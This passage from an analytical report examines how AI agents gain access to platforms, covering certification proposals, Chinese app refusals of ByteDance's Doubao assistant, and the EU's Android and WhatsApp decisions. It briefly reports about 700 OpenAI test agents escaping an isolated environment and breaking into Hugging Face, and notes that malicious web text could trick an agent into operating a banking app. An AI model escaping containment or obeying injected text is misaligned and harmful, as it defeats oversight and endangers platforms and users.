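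A certificate under the draft would be weaker than one in the model. It would create a presumption that an agent meets its duties to users, such as protecting their data and following their instructions. The platform could still refuse the agent under its own security standards, but would have to explain why and report the refusal to the FTC. The provider could appeal and would have 14 days to fix the problem, though the draft still has that figure in brackets.

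The draft bars any certifier that is owned or controlled by a single provider or platform, or that gets most of its revenue from one. But a certifier that earned a third of its revenue from each of three agent providers would qualify, and would still have a reason to please all three.

A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows why that matters. Industrial plants there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that these auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when true emissions were typically higher. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had others recheck their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and their plants polluted less. The experiment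 made these changes together, so it doesn't show that central payment alone would be enough. Pollution is also easier to measure than an agent's behaviour.

A private certificate for agents, AIUC-1, has existed since 2025. The company that writes the standard also runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents, as the security executive Lenny Zeltser explains in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. The agent's provider chooses the auditor and which agent to certify. The company's founders argue that selling insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because they lose money if a certified agent causes losses. That incentive applies only to losses the insurance covers. A sceptical buyer can ignore the certificate for now, but a platform couldn't if the law gave certified agents a right of access.

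Large agent providers might also welcome an expensive test. If certification cost $500,000 a year, a provider with 10 million users would pay 5 cents per user, and one with 10,000 users would pay $50. Under Warner's draft, even a person who runs an agent only for herself would have to register, although the FTC could let her vouch for her own compliance.

The FTC may not be neutral. Ellen Goodman (2026) points out in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* that the Supreme Court has upheld the president's power to dismiss the heads of independent agencies. If the FTC decides which agents may register, it could therefore face political pressure to favour some companies.

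### Certifying an agent that keeps changing

Agents can change quickly, as OpenAI's cloud browser did when it gained support for sign-ins in August 2026. Warner's draft would give the FTC or a certifier 180 days to evaluate a registration, and an agent might change several times during that period.

*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) notes that no formal protocol yet covers how certifiers should issue a certificate, retest an agent when monitoring shows that its behaviour has changed, or revoke the certificate after a safety incident. It also warns that results from different auditors aren't comparable without a common benchmark. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds that the safeguards in the EU's AI Act are also poorly suited to agents whose behaviour changes as they operate. AIUC-1 combines a yearly audit with quarterly retests, and Zeltser advises buyers to check which model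 versions the audit covered.

Providers might delay security fixes if every update required a full test, but without any retesting a certificate could soon be out of date. One compromise would be to certify the controls around the model in detail and retest the model on a sample of tasks after each update. For example, the airline enforces the traveller's $150 limit whichever model the agent uses, but the choice of flight depends on the model.

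Warner's draft would require agents to keep records of their actions. A list of clicks and purchases is feasible, but Goodman notes that nobody can yet produce a reliable account of why an agent acted as it did. Without that account, an auditor may struggle to tell whether an agent made a mistake or favoured its provider. NIST, the US federal standards agency, is running an initiative on agent standards that includes research on security and identity.

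### Making the platform justify its refusal

Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, also want to protect users' agents, but they would make the platform justify a refusal instead of making the agent pass a test. By normative infrastructure they mean the laws, norms and practices that govern where agents may go. They propose three principles:

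- **Delegation.** A person who may use a service should normally be able to use it through an authenticated agent.
- **Transparency.** Platforms should disclose which agents they restrict and why, and agents should identify themselves and the people they act for. Where people may visit anonymously, an agent would have to show only that someone had authorised it.
- **Proportional restriction.** A platform should restrict agents only to address a concrete risk, which it could show through past incidents, audits or safety tests. The restriction has to reduce that risk, no milder measure can do the job, and its costs must not outweigh its benefits.

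The case for delegation rests on an analogy between an agent and a relative who makes medical decisions for a patient. Blocking the relative also blocks the patient's own choice. A platform might reply that it can forbid customers to share an account with a friend, so it should be able to forbid agents too. Pattison and colleagues answer that the friend might otherwise have paid for an account, while an agent would never have been a customer. Their answer is convincing for a newspaper subscription but less so for Muse, because Meta gains users and possibly data from every site that Muse can enter. Under their proposal, an agent that also collected training data for its provider would exceed the user's authority.

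They are more tentative about advertising, writing that a platform's wish to protect its advertising income "may also turn out to be illegitimate grounds for blocking" because people may lawfully use ad blockers. But the freedom to use an ad blocker doesn't oblige sites to serve people who use one, and some sites turn them away.

This approach spares small providers the cost of a certificate, but they learn whether a refusal is lawful only after they have invested. Suppose, in the invented example, that the platform has a chance q of still being able to block the agent lawfully and so demand half its value. The user and the provider expect to receive 100 − 50q, so investing 60 is worthwhile as long as q is below 80%. Even an uncertain right could therefore prevent hold-up. But the right would not reduce the harm of 50 unless platforms could show the risk and insist on safety measures.

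Pattison and colleagues think the FTC could already act against a platform that advertises full access while secretly slowing or blocking agents, since this might deceive customers. They doubt the agency could create a general right of access without new legislation.

### The case for leaving the decision to platforms

Platforms own their servers, and American antitrust law doesn't generally oblige a company to help its competitors, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004). Pattison and colleagues reply that they want to change the law, and that the law already protects other software that runs between a platform and its users, such as screen readers for blind people.

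Platforms also told Pattison and colleagues that one request to an agent can produce 20 times as much traffic as a person would. That justifies a limit or a fee more than a ban. Warner's draft would let platforms charge for heavy use, as long as the fee was roughly proportional to the cost, complexity and risk of providing access.

Security is a stronger reason for caution. Davis Wright Tremaine says the bill leaves open how far compulsory access would give attackers new ways in. It also describes an incident in July 2026 in which about 700 agents that OpenAI was testing escaped a supposedly isolated environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. These were not consumer agents, but OpenAI is an established provider that would probably pass a certifier's checks. A platform may therefore reasonably want the power to act on what it sees on its own servers.

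A protected right could also discourage platforms from investing. The model excludes this effect by assuming that UA doesn't depend on p, so the right lowers the platform's share but not its return on further investment. In the simulation, the platform even invests slightly more under user control (1.18) than under platform control (1.16). But an agent that shops at Amazon through a customer's browser still relies on Amazon's search and fraud checks. If improving these also increased UA, it would strengthen the other side's bargaining position, and Amazon would have less reason to improve them.

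Finally, a contract might solve the problem without a new right. Suppose that in the invented example the marketplace bears all the harm and signs a binding agreement before anyone invests. The agreement could require the safety measures that cost 10, and the parties could share the same total of 25 without a public certifier. A contract works less well when the harm falls on people outside it, such as friends whose messages an agent reads, or when nobody can predict how the agent and the site will change. It may also fail if the marketplace has its own shopping agent, because keeping a rival out could be worth more to the marketplace than any fee the rival could pay.

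## How control of access shifts competition between agents and services

A marketplace with its own shopping agent can gain by refusing a rival agent, even one that would bring it sales. The refusal is foreclosure if it denies the rival customers or inputs it needs to compete. Conversely, people may come to rely on one agent, whose provider then decides which shops they see and on what terms. Autorité de la concurrence's *AI agents* (2026), which summarises the French competition authority's July opinion on the sector, warns of both risks.

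### Defaults, permissions and self-preference

An agent on a phone depends on companies that may compete with it. According to *AI Agents and Ecosystems Contestability* (Bostoen and Krämer, 2024), an agent booking a trip may need the phone's location, calendar, maps and browser. It may also need to run in the background without draining the battery and to respond to voice commands, and the operating system controls both. It also needs access to transport and payment services. An operating system's maker can hold back a rival agent by denying it any of these functions while keeping them for its own.

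Defaults can have a similar effect without any refusal, because many people use whichever assistant comes with their phone. In September 2025, the assistants of China's six largest phone makers had 535 million users, against 287 million for standalone AI apps, according to QuestMobile figures in Caixin Global's *ByteDance Riles Smartphone Ecosystem With AI Pitch* (2025). The Autorité de la concurrence considers launching an agent fairly easy, since a new company can build on another company's model. It considers growth harder, because a company without its own phone, browser or messaging app has to spend heavily to reach users.

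A company can also admit rival agents but treat its own better, which competition lawyers call self-preferencing. For example, a messaging app might let its own agent send messages immediately but require every other agent to ask the user to confirm. This requirement could be a sensible precaution against unfamiliar software, but it is harder to defend if a rival accepts the same security checks as the app's own agent and must still ask for confirmation.

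### Chinese apps and the Doubao phone

On 1 December 2025, TikTok's owner, ByteDance, launched an assistant based on its AI model Doubao. It came on the Nubia M153, a ZTE phone that cost 3,499 yuan (about $495). The assistant could read the screen and press buttons in other companies' apps. It could do this in the background, whereas ordinary accessibility tools need the app to be open on the screen (GeekPark [极客公园], *第一款AI手机，被半个互联网“拒”了*, 2026).

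Two days later, users reported that Tencent's messaging app WeChat had logged them out when the assistant tried to operate it. Apps from two large banks told customers to switch the assistant off before continuing, according to Yicai Global's *WeChat, Some Chinese Banking Apps Block Access to ByteDance's New AI Agent*. WeChat said it had taken no specific action and that the assistant might have triggered existing security controls. ByteDance then restricted the assistant in financial apps, competitive games and apps that reward users for activity. A source denied press reports that regulators had summoned ByteDance's executives, according to TechNode's *ByteDance denies reports of regulatory meeting over Doubao AI phone* (2025).

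Singapore Management University's *Why ByteDance's AI phone hit a wall* reports that Pradeep Varakantham, a computer scientist at the university, was surprised that ZTE had granted such deep permissions on the phone without the app developers' consent.

For the consumer version, ByteDance did ask app developers for permission. On 14 September 2026 it published the Screen Automation Execution Protocol (SAEP), which lets a developer declare what the assistant may do in its app. The developer can refuse all automation or restrict certain actions, such as taking screenshots, simulating taps or changing content, according to 罗 (2026), in *豆包手机公布拒绝操作应用清单，腾讯阿里快手美团关联生态应用榜上有名*, a Beijing News report. The new phone, the Nubia NaviX Ultra, went on sale on 16 September. Two days later, Hsiao (2026), in *ByteDance's second AI-agent phone drops forced automation for permission*, wrote that a model's ability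 to operate a phone was no longer in question, but that apps mostly did not yet allow it.

For the first 30 days, the assistant was to operate only apps whose developers had agreed. After that, ByteDance would open the remaining apps in stages, according to their risk, unless the developer refused. Silence therefore counts as consent, which helps ByteDance with small developers who have never heard of the protocol. When the 30 days ended on 14 October, ByteDance published a list of refusals that reached 155 apps by the end of the day. Four large groups accounted for almost three quarters of the list: Tencent and its affiliates (66 apps), Alibaba's group (23), the video company Kuaishou (14) and the delivery company Meituan (11). Owners of the phone can still use all these apps by hand.

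The list doesn't include reasons. Rivalry is a plausible one for Tencent and Alibaba, because both are building their own agents. In June 2026, WeChat published guidelines for companies wanting to connect their services to its AI agent. Meituan and the ride-hailing company Didi both joined, and both refused Doubao, according to *对豆包“说不” 互联网巨头争夺AI流量入口* (中国商报, China Business Herald, 2026). Alibaba's shopping and payment apps, Taobao and Alipay, also refused Doubao but work with Alibaba's own assistant, Qwen.

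Meituan and Didi connected their own services to WeChat's agent, so they do not object to agents in general. They may object to Doubao's method, which is to press buttons in their apps.

Other refusals fit the security explanation better. The list includes two large banks and China's three biggest telecom operators, whose main businesses don't compete with a phone assistant. *151款应用拒绝接入豆包手机助手，微信、淘宝、王者荣耀、DeepSeek在列* (吕, 2026), a report for the business news outlet Yicai, points out that shopping apps have to prevent unauthorised payments and competitive games have to prevent cheating. The AI companies DeepSeek and Moonshot, which makes Kimi, also refused access that would have let Doubao use their chatbots to complete its own tasks.

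Tencent's treatment of other assistants is useful evidence of whether it is protecting security or foreclosing competition. *WeChat to take commands from AI assistants in major shift for Tencent* (Chang, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Tencent began letting phone makers' assistants send WeChat messages and start calls. Honor's assistant was the first, and Huawei, Xiaomi, Oppo and Vivo were expected to follow. These functions are much narrower than reading and operating the whole app. If Tencent offered ByteDance the same functions and ByteDance insisted on controlling the screen, Tencent's security argument would be strong. If Tencent refused ByteDance even these functions, the refusal would look much more like foreclosure. Tencent was protecting WeChat from competitors long before the Doubao phone. In 2020, according to Caixin Global, it blocked links from workplace apps owned by Alibaba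 and ByteDance.

The Chinese government has allowed agent phones without forcing apps to work with them. The NaviX Ultra was the first to receive network approval, in late August, and four more followed on 29 September (Yicai Global, *China Clears Four More AI Agent Smartphones for Network Access*). On 6 November, the industry ministry issued a notice encouraging app developers to declare whether agents may call their apps (周, 2026, *工业和信息化部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理*, Xinhua). The notice's approach resembles ByteDance's protocol and leaves the choice to the developer. Varakantham thinks coexistence will require compromises such as paid interfaces and revenue sharing.

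### Can agents get in anyway?

*LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* (Marro and Torr, 2026) argues that agents will make closed platforms hard to sustain. A walled garden is a service that keeps its users by making it hard for them to take their data elsewhere or for outsiders to reach them. Two services that want to exchange data usually need custom software to translate between their formats, and somebody has to update it whenever either service changes. An agent can write that software in minutes. If a service offers no official channel, the agent can use the service's ordinary web pages instead. Marro and Torr conclude that connecting services has become cheap and "effectively unavoidable".

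Their main evidence for the second point is that agents have become better at using websites. On WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on realistic sites, the best success rate rose from 8.87% in March 2023 to 71.6% in January 2026, close to the human score of 78.24%. But WebArena's sites are copies that researchers run on their own servers, and nobody is trying to keep the agent out. Real services can shut out even a capable agent, as WeChat did when it logged out users of the Doubao assistant, which was able to operate the app.

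A service may act against a phone that has an agent installed, even if the agent is not operating the service. In September 2026, NaviX Ultra owners reported that Tencent's game Honor of Kings warned them about their device and logged them out. ByteDance said its assistant had not operated the game, and the cause remained unconfirmed in mid-October, according to Yicai Global's *WeChat, Taobao, Honor of Kings Among 151 Apps to Reject Doubao Phone*. ByteDance has promised to respect services' refusals.

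Marro and Torr acknowledge that terms of service often forbid automated access and that platforms have begun to defend against it. Their argument is strongest where services are separate only because nobody has paid to connect them. For example, a charity can now link an old membership database to a mailing service without hiring a programmer. The argument is weaker where the owner wants to keep a service closed and can detect the agent. Browser agents on a customer's own computer fall in between, because they are harder to detect and, after the Perplexity ruling, harder to challenge under US hacking law.

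Even where agents open closed platforms, users could become dependent on the agents instead. Marro and Torr warn of lock-in to particular agent frameworks.

### Armstrong's competitive bottleneck

Mark Armstrong's *Competition in Two-Sided Markets* (2006) describes a "competitive bottleneck", which arises when people on one side of a market each use only one platform. If each person uses only one agent, a hotel that wants to reach everybody has to be available on every agent, because being on OpenAI's agent does not help it reach people who use only Meta's. The two agents compete for users but not for hotels, so each can charge hotels as if it were a monopolist.

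Suppose a hotel earns g on each booking before it pays any fee, and an agent charges f per booking. If the hotel leaves the agent, a share m of those guests will still book the hotel through another route, which costs the hotel f′ per booking. The hotel does better by staying if

g − f ≥ m(g − f′)

so the most the agent can charge is

f = g − m(g − f′)

A hypothetical hotel earns $20 per booking before any agent's fee. If none of the agent's users would book any other way, the agent can charge the hotel up to the full $20. If three quarters of them would otherwise book on the hotel's own website, at no extra cost to the hotel, the most the agent can charge falls to $5. If those three quarters would instead use a second agent that charges $4, the first agent can charge up to $8.

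A second agent doesn't help the hotel if it charges as much as the first, because the hotel saves nothing by switching. But when many people use both agents, each agent has a reason to undercut the other. If one cuts its fee, the hotel may leave the other, and the agent with the lower fee then receives the bookings of the users they share. When each person uses only one agent, there are no shared users to win this way.

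The fee limit does not depend directly on the agent's size. A small agent can charge a high fee per booking if its users never look elsewhere, although the hotel loses less in total by refusing it. A high fee does not necessarily make the agent's provider rich, because in Armstrong's model providers compete for users by passing much of the money on to them, for example by offering the agent free. Users can therefore be content even though services pay too much and some services they would have liked to find drop out.

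Agents have probably not reached this position yet. The Autorité de la concurrence found that less than 5% of online shops' traffic came from agents, but that the share could reach 20% to 25% by 2030. It also found that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic held more than 84% of the market, but whether an agent becomes a bottleneck depends less on this concentration than on how many people use a single agent. The ranking can also change quickly. Meta was not among the three leaders in July, but by October it and OpenAI together sent most of the agent requests that HUMAN Security observed. Market share and requests are different measures, but the change suggests that a company with billions of users can still enter the market.

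The French authority expects switching to become harder as agents build up histories of their users. An agent that has a record of a family's diets, seat preferences and past orders saves them time, and a new agent would have to collect all of that information again.

### Directories, fees and ranking

Besides controlling the connector directory, an agent provider decides which connectors the agent calls for a task and how many offers the user sees. It can also charge for sales. When OpenAI introduced checkout inside ChatGPT in September 2025, *Buy it in ChatGPT* said that merchants would pay a small fee on completed purchases and that the fee would not influence product results. But if several merchants sold the same product, ChatGPT's ranking of them could depend partly on whether each had enabled checkout. A merchant that didn't enable checkout could therefore rank lower, even though no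 one had bought an advertisement.

Directory rules can exclude whole types of business. In late 2025, OpenAI's rules for apps in ChatGPT limited sales to physical goods and prohibited advertisements, and Anthropic's directory rules prohibited connectors that moved money for users. A provider may have good safety reasons to ban payment connectors, since a faulty one can do more damage than a faulty recipe search. The ban also keeps payment companies away from the provider's users until the provider lifts it, perhaps after launching its own payment product. These rules were early terms, and the products have changed since, most recently with OpenAI's Wallet.

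A shared standard such as MCP only partly solves the problem. It lets an airline offer nearly the same connector to every agent, which reduces the cost of being on all of them. But some people use only one agent, and the airline still has to go through that agent to reach them. Standards can also give companies power, and the French authority warns against letting one company control them.

When a customer buys through an agent, the shop loses information as well as fees. It no longer sees what she looked at before deciding, which may make it harder to improve its service. The agent's provider sees that information and could use it to promote its own products or partners.

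### What agents choose in experiments

An agent can favour some sellers even if nobody has paid for that. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues had AI models shop on a mock marketplace. They randomly varied each product's position, price, rating, reviews and labels to measure how much each feature affected the models' choices. All the models favoured products in the top row, but different models preferred different columns. A "sponsored" label made a purchase less likely, while an endorsement from the marketplace made it more likely.

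These results suggest that a marketplace keeps some influence over the agents it admits. Sponsored places are less effective on agents than on human shoppers, but the marketplace can still move a product to the top row or endorse it. Sellers have some influence too. Allouah and colleagues had another AI model make small changes to a product's description, and in some cases the changes substantially increased the product's share of purchases.

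The models also differed in which product they bought most often, and purchases sometimes concentrated on a few items. If most people used the same model, a brand it happened to favour could gain a large share of the market. A small brand would have little chance to find out why, and shoppers who delegated the whole purchase might never see the alternatives.

In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Microsoft researchers simulated a market with agents acting for both customers and businesses. In their first experiments, 100 customer agents searched among 300 business agents, exchanged messages with several and chose an offer. All the models they tested strongly favoured the first offer they received, which gave speed an advantage of 10 to 30 times over quality. A business in such a market would gain more by responding faster than by improving what it sells. Whoever controls the order in which offers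 arrive could also largely determine which businesses are chosen.

Both experiments tested 2025 models in invented markets, so these effects may be larger or smaller in current agents. A provider could also reduce them, for example by shuffling the products or making the agent wait for several offers before choosing. The experiments measured unintended biases and can't show whether a provider deliberately favours businesses that pay it. To test that, an auditor could send an agent many identical requests, randomly vary which merchants pay a commission, and see whether the recommendations change.

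### Developers who build on agent platforms

Power over services also affects whether anybody builds good tools for agents. *Developer Investment in Agentic Platforms* (Xie, 2026) models developers who write specialised agents for a larger platform, which supplies users and tasks. A developer might spend months connecting a purchasing agent to suppliers and building a record of completed orders. After that, the platform can raise its fees, send the agent fewer tasks or promote its own version. This is the hold-up problem that Zhang and Xu described, except that here the agent platform makes the demand.

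Xie asks whether a right to leave would help. Under such a right, which the paper calls portability, the developer can take its settings, task records and authorised data to a competing platform. The order of events is important:

1. The original platform commits to how much developers may export and how well it will verify their records.
2. A competing platform decides how much of an imported record it will recognise.
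3. Developers invest.
4. The original platform sets its fees, which it could not credibly promise in advance.
5. Developers stay, leave or use both platforms.

In the basic version, the original platform takes everything except what the developer could earn elsewhere. Suppose a unit of the developer's work is worth $10 on the original platform and r dollars elsewhere, and building e units costs e²/2 dollars. The developer expects only r dollars per unit, so it builds r units, and the original platform keeps (10 − r) × r dollars. These figures are invented and leave out the costs of portability.

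| Worth of a unit elsewhere | Units built | Platform keeps | Developer's profit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 2 | $16.00 | $2.00 | $18.00 |
| $5 | 5 | $25.00 | $12.50 | $37.50 |
| $8 | 8 | $16.00 | $32.00 | $48.00 |

The platform earns more when it lets developers take some of their work elsewhere, because they then build more. Beyond $5, the extra work no longer makes up for the larger share that developers keep, so the platform stops there, even though the total would keep rising. If portability cost the platform more than $9 per developer, it would prefer the first row.

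Another reason for the platform to encourage investment is that improving one agent can make others more useful. Suppose a purchase needs a search agent that succeeds 80% of the time and a payment agent that succeeds 50% of the time, so 40% of purchases succeed. Raising the payment agent's success rate to 90% means 72% of purchases succeed, which also benefits the search agent's developer. The payment agent's developer doesn't receive that benefit, so it invests too little even if the law fully protects what it earns directly.

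Portability carries risks, since an exported record may contain private data or describe a version of the agent that no longer exists. Better verification reduces these risks and makes a competitor more willing to accept the record. But it also makes it easier to leave the original platform, which may therefore not want to pay for it. Xie finds that platforms are too closed when their losses from portability are mainly gains for other companies. They can be too open when moving records creates enough duplicated work or security risk.

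The model fits a specialist developer better than an airline that writes a connector, because the airline's main assets are its planes and customers. It also doesn't measure how large these effects are in practice. But it implies that agent platforms have a selfish reason to limit their own power, at least while they still need developers to build for them.

### Model suppliers that compete with their customers

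An agent provider can face the same problem with its own supplier. In June 2025, Anthropic gave the coding tool Windsurf less than a week's notice before sharply reducing its direct access to Claude models. OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf, and Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan told TechCrunch that it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. Windsurf regained its access after Cognition bought it in July. In August, Wired reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's own access to Claude for breaking terms that prohibited customers from using the service to build competing products.

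Anthropic had an understandable reason not to supply a direct competitor. But it also sells a coding agent, so some of the companies that depend on its models are its rivals. Windsurf could still offer other companies' models, which limited the damage. A sudden switch is harder for an agent maker that has tuned its prompts and tests to one model, and its users may have chosen the agent for that model.

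The Autorité de la concurrence recommends that regulators watch the marketplaces where companies obtain models, as well as large companies' investments in competing agent developers. It also urges companies that own both agents and other services to open those services to rival agents, and wants users to be able to switch agents without losing much information. For now it prefers guidance and full use of existing law to new legislation, and says any new rules should come from the EU.

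## Rules that oblige platforms to let rival agents in

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) can force a platform to admit a competitor's agent. Since March 2024, it has required a few very large technology companies to open certain services to other businesses. Its duties depend on the kind of service, so a rival agent has a strong claim to the functions of an Android phone but almost none to Amazon's shop.

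### How the Digital Markets Act applies to agents

The DMA covers ten kinds of "core platform service": marketplaces and app stores, search engines, social networks, video-sharing sites, messaging apps, operating systems, web browsers, virtual assistants, cloud computing and online advertising. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can designate a company as a gatekeeper for one or more of these services. It normally does so if the service has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU, and the company has at least €7.5 billion in annual EU revenue or a market value of at least €75 billion. It can also designate a smaller company after an investigation. By April 2026 there were seven gatekeepers with 23 listed services, according to the *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026).

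The most important duty for agents is the interoperability obligation in Article 6(7), which applies to listed operating systems and virtual assistants. It requires the designated gatekeeper to let other companies' products work with its own by giving those companies free and effective access to the same hardware and software features that its own services use. On Android, rival agents are therefore entitled to the functions that Google gives its own agent, Gemini, but not to functions that it withholds from Gemini. For example, if Gemini can press buttons in a taxi app, a rival agent must be able to do so too.

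Article 6(7) also allows "strictly necessary and proportionate measures" to protect the integrity of the operating system, if the designated gatekeeper justifies them. This puts the burden on Google to justify a restriction, rather than on a rival to prove that access is safe without one.

The Brussels think tank Bruegel (2026) gives an economic reason for singling out operating systems. Most people carry only one phone, so a company that wants to serve them needs access to that phone. This is an example of Armstrong's competitive bottleneck, with the operating system as the platform between companies and users.

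Many disputes over agents fall outside Article 6(7). Amazon's shop is on the Commission's list, but as a marketplace, which carries different duties. One of them, Article 6(9), lets users authorise a third party to fetch their data continuously and free of charge. A European customer could probably use it to let an agent read her Amazon order history, but not to make Amazon accept an order from the agent. WhatsApp is listed as a messaging app and must open itself to other messaging services, but that duty doesn't help an AI assistant. Delta, Yelp and the banks that have shut agents out are not on the list.

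Most agent providers have no duties under the DMA either. OpenAI can claim access to Android for its agents without having to list an airline in its connector directory. It would have duties only if the Commission designated it as a gatekeeper for one of the ten kinds of service the DMA covers.

### Eleven functions of an Android phone

On 27 January 2026 the European Commission opened proceedings to specify what Article 6(7) requires of Google for AI services. About 60% of mobile users in the EU have an Android device. According to the Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, many of the functions that an assistant needs were available almost exclusively to Gemini. The final decision covers 11 features.

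| Purpose | Open to any AI service | Google may require a certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the agent | Holding down the home button; wake words | None |
| Understanding the situation | Live data from the microphone, camera, screen and speakers | Central access to data that apps store on the phone; suggestions based on context |
| Acting | None | Calling functions that apps offer; screen automation; changing system settings |
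| Computing resources | Models already on the phone; the agent's own models; running in the background | None |

Suppose the traveller from the flight example prefers another company's agent to Gemini. With these features, she could start it with its wake word while the screen is off, and it could find her booking number in an email. If the airline's app offers a function for changing bookings, the agent could call it. If not, the agent could open the app in a separate virtual window and tap through it while she used the phone for something else. Android currently reserves this last method, called screen automation, for Google's own services.

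The decision binds Google, not the airline. The agent can call an app's functions only if the app's developer has made them available. For screen automation, the Commission says the user must consent but does not mention the developer's consent, whereas ByteDance's protocol in China lets developers refuse. An airline that objected could still try to detect the agent and log the traveller out, as WeChat did to users of the Doubao phone.

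The European Commission (2026) took comments until 13 May on draft measures that listed 13 features. The final version no longer lists proactive suggestions separately, though rivals can still offer them under another heading. It also appears to have merged access to Google's own apps, such as Gmail and Maps, into the functions that agents can call.

Google objected on security grounds, warning that deep, system-level permissions for outside apps would bypass hardware safeguards and risk a catastrophe, according to *Rival AI assistants could soon gain full access to Android features* (Siddiqui, 2026). The danger is real, because an agent that can operate any app can operate a banking app, and malicious text on a web page might trick it into doing so. But Gemini reads the same web pages, so Google's argument supports limits on every agent better than it supports reserving the function for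 Gemini.

The final decision of 16 July gave Google part of what it wanted. For five of the 11 features, Google may require services to meet objective and non-discriminatory standards of privacy, security and integrity before giving them access. Google and independent third parties will certify the services. They must decide within four weeks and may not add commercial conditions. The five features include screen brightness but not live microphone and camera data, which many users would consider at least as sensitive.

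Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) argues that this leaves Google with too much control. The five features are close to the ones a rival most needs. Google approves the outside certifiers, can revoke certificates and appoints the body that hears appeals. It can also suspend a certified assistant on "a consistent body of evidence" of harmful practices, and the decision sets no threshold for how strong that evidence must be. Some criteria are also vague. For example, an assistant must be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", which is harder to check than whether a function responds when called.

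The same analysis finds a conflict with an earlier decision on how Apple must open iOS to connected devices. In that decision, the Commission refused to let Apple choose who could benefit, because trust is a subjective judgement that outsiders can't verify. It also held that Article 6(7) allows restrictions only to protect integrity, since lawmakers had considered adding cyber security and data protection as grounds and rejected them. The Android certificate also covers security and privacy. According to Wolters Kluwer, the most likely explanation is that the Commission sees agents as a different kind of risk from devices. That is a good reason for a test, since agents can do things that devices such as headphones can't, like sending money. It is a weaker reason for giving Google such a large part in running the test, because Google competes with the agents it would be judging, and that is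 the situation where Zhang and Xu's case for independent auditors is strongest.

Google must publish draft terms for certification by 1 February 2027 and accept applications from 1 May. It must open the features by 1 August 2027, several months later than in the draft, and has a further year to let several assistants listen for their own wake words at once. It must also report its progress to the Commission, but only the final report on each feature will automatically come with a public version. Rival developers may therefore learn of a problem only when they try to use the finished feature.

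The decision is binding, but specification proceedings can't end in a fine (European Commission, *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android*, 2026). The Commission would need a separate case to impose one. Google has appealed to the EU's General Court, arguing that the decision would weaken privacy safeguards and create security risks (Telecompaper, *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data*). It also says Android is already open to other services (Euronews, *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'*, 2026). An appeal doesn't automatically suspend a Commission decision, so the deadlines stand unless the court orders otherwise.

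Rules like these can also have drawbacks for users. When Google adds a function to one of the 11 features for its own services, it must offer the function to rivals at the same time. A company under such a duty may prefer to launch later in Europe, or not at all. Agence Europe's *Meta has five days to restore free access to its WhatsApp platform* reported that Apple blamed the DMA in June 2026 for delaying its new Siri AI in the EU, and that the Commission rejected the accusation the next day. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of such a delay comes from engineering and how much from a wish to pressure the regulator.

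### WhatsApp and the interim order

Until January 2026, people in Europe could chat with ChatGPT, Perplexity or smaller assistants such as Luzia and Poke inside WhatsApp. The assistants used the WhatsApp for Business API, which lets companies connect their own systems to the app. On 15 October 2025 Meta announced a ban on other companies' general-purpose assistants, to take effect three months later, but kept its own assistant, Meta AI, in the app.

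This API lets people message an assistant as a contact. It doesn't let the assistant read their other chats or message their friends. The Doubao phone's assistant could do both in WeChat by operating the app's screen. The case is therefore about how agents reach users, and a win for the Commission would not establish a right for agents to act in a user's WhatsApp account.

In December 2025, the competition authority in Italy, which has 37 million WhatsApp users, imposed interim measures on Meta (PPC Land, *EU pushes Meta toward interim measures over WhatsApp AI lockout*). The European Commission opened its own investigation the same month and sent Meta its objections in February. Meta readmitted rival AI chatbots for a fee in March and offered them a free month in May (Hancock, *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots*). The Commission considered the fee equivalent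 to the ban, and on 9 June it gave Meta five working days to restore free access on the old terms.

The European Commission acted under Article 102 of the EU treaty, which prohibits companies from abusing a dominant position. According to its *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026), it can issue an interim order only if the company appears at first sight to have broken competition law and there is an urgent need to prevent serious and irreparable harm to competition. The Commission doesn't have to finish proving its case first, though Steptoe's *Must Meta open WhatsApp to competing AI assistants* describes the burden of proof as fairly high. If Meta disobeys the order, it risks a fine of up to 10% of its annual turnover and daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover.

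On the first condition, the Commission found that WhatsApp had probably been dominant among consumer messaging apps in Europe since at least January 2023. It described Meta's conduct as refusing access to an infrastructure "developed for and previously open to third parties". That wording matters because it affects which legal test applies. Under an older line of EU cases, a dominant company had to share a facility only if rivals could not do without it, and ChatGPT can plainly do without WhatsApp. But in a February 2025 ruling on Google's refusal to let a car-charging app work with Android Auto, the EU's Court of Justice held that this strict condition does not apply to a platform that its owner developed for other companies to use as well. The owner may still refuse if access would endanger the platform's integrity or security, and may ask for an appropriate payment.

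Under that ruling, a fee is not unlawful in itself, so the outcome may depend largely on how high Meta's fee was. Ribera (2026) said in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* that competitors could not sustain the fee. The Commission would have a harder case against Amazon for refusing to let Muse in, because Amazon built its shop for shoppers and sellers and never opened it to other companies' agents.

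Meta called the order "regulatory over-reach subsidised by the many European companies that pay" for WhatsApp's business product (The Irish Times, 2026). It has a point that OpenAI hardly needs free access, and a fee based on Meta's costs might have been fairer to other business customers. But restoring terms that Meta itself had chosen was quicker, because the Commission would have had to calculate a fee, probably against Meta's objections, while the rivals stayed out.

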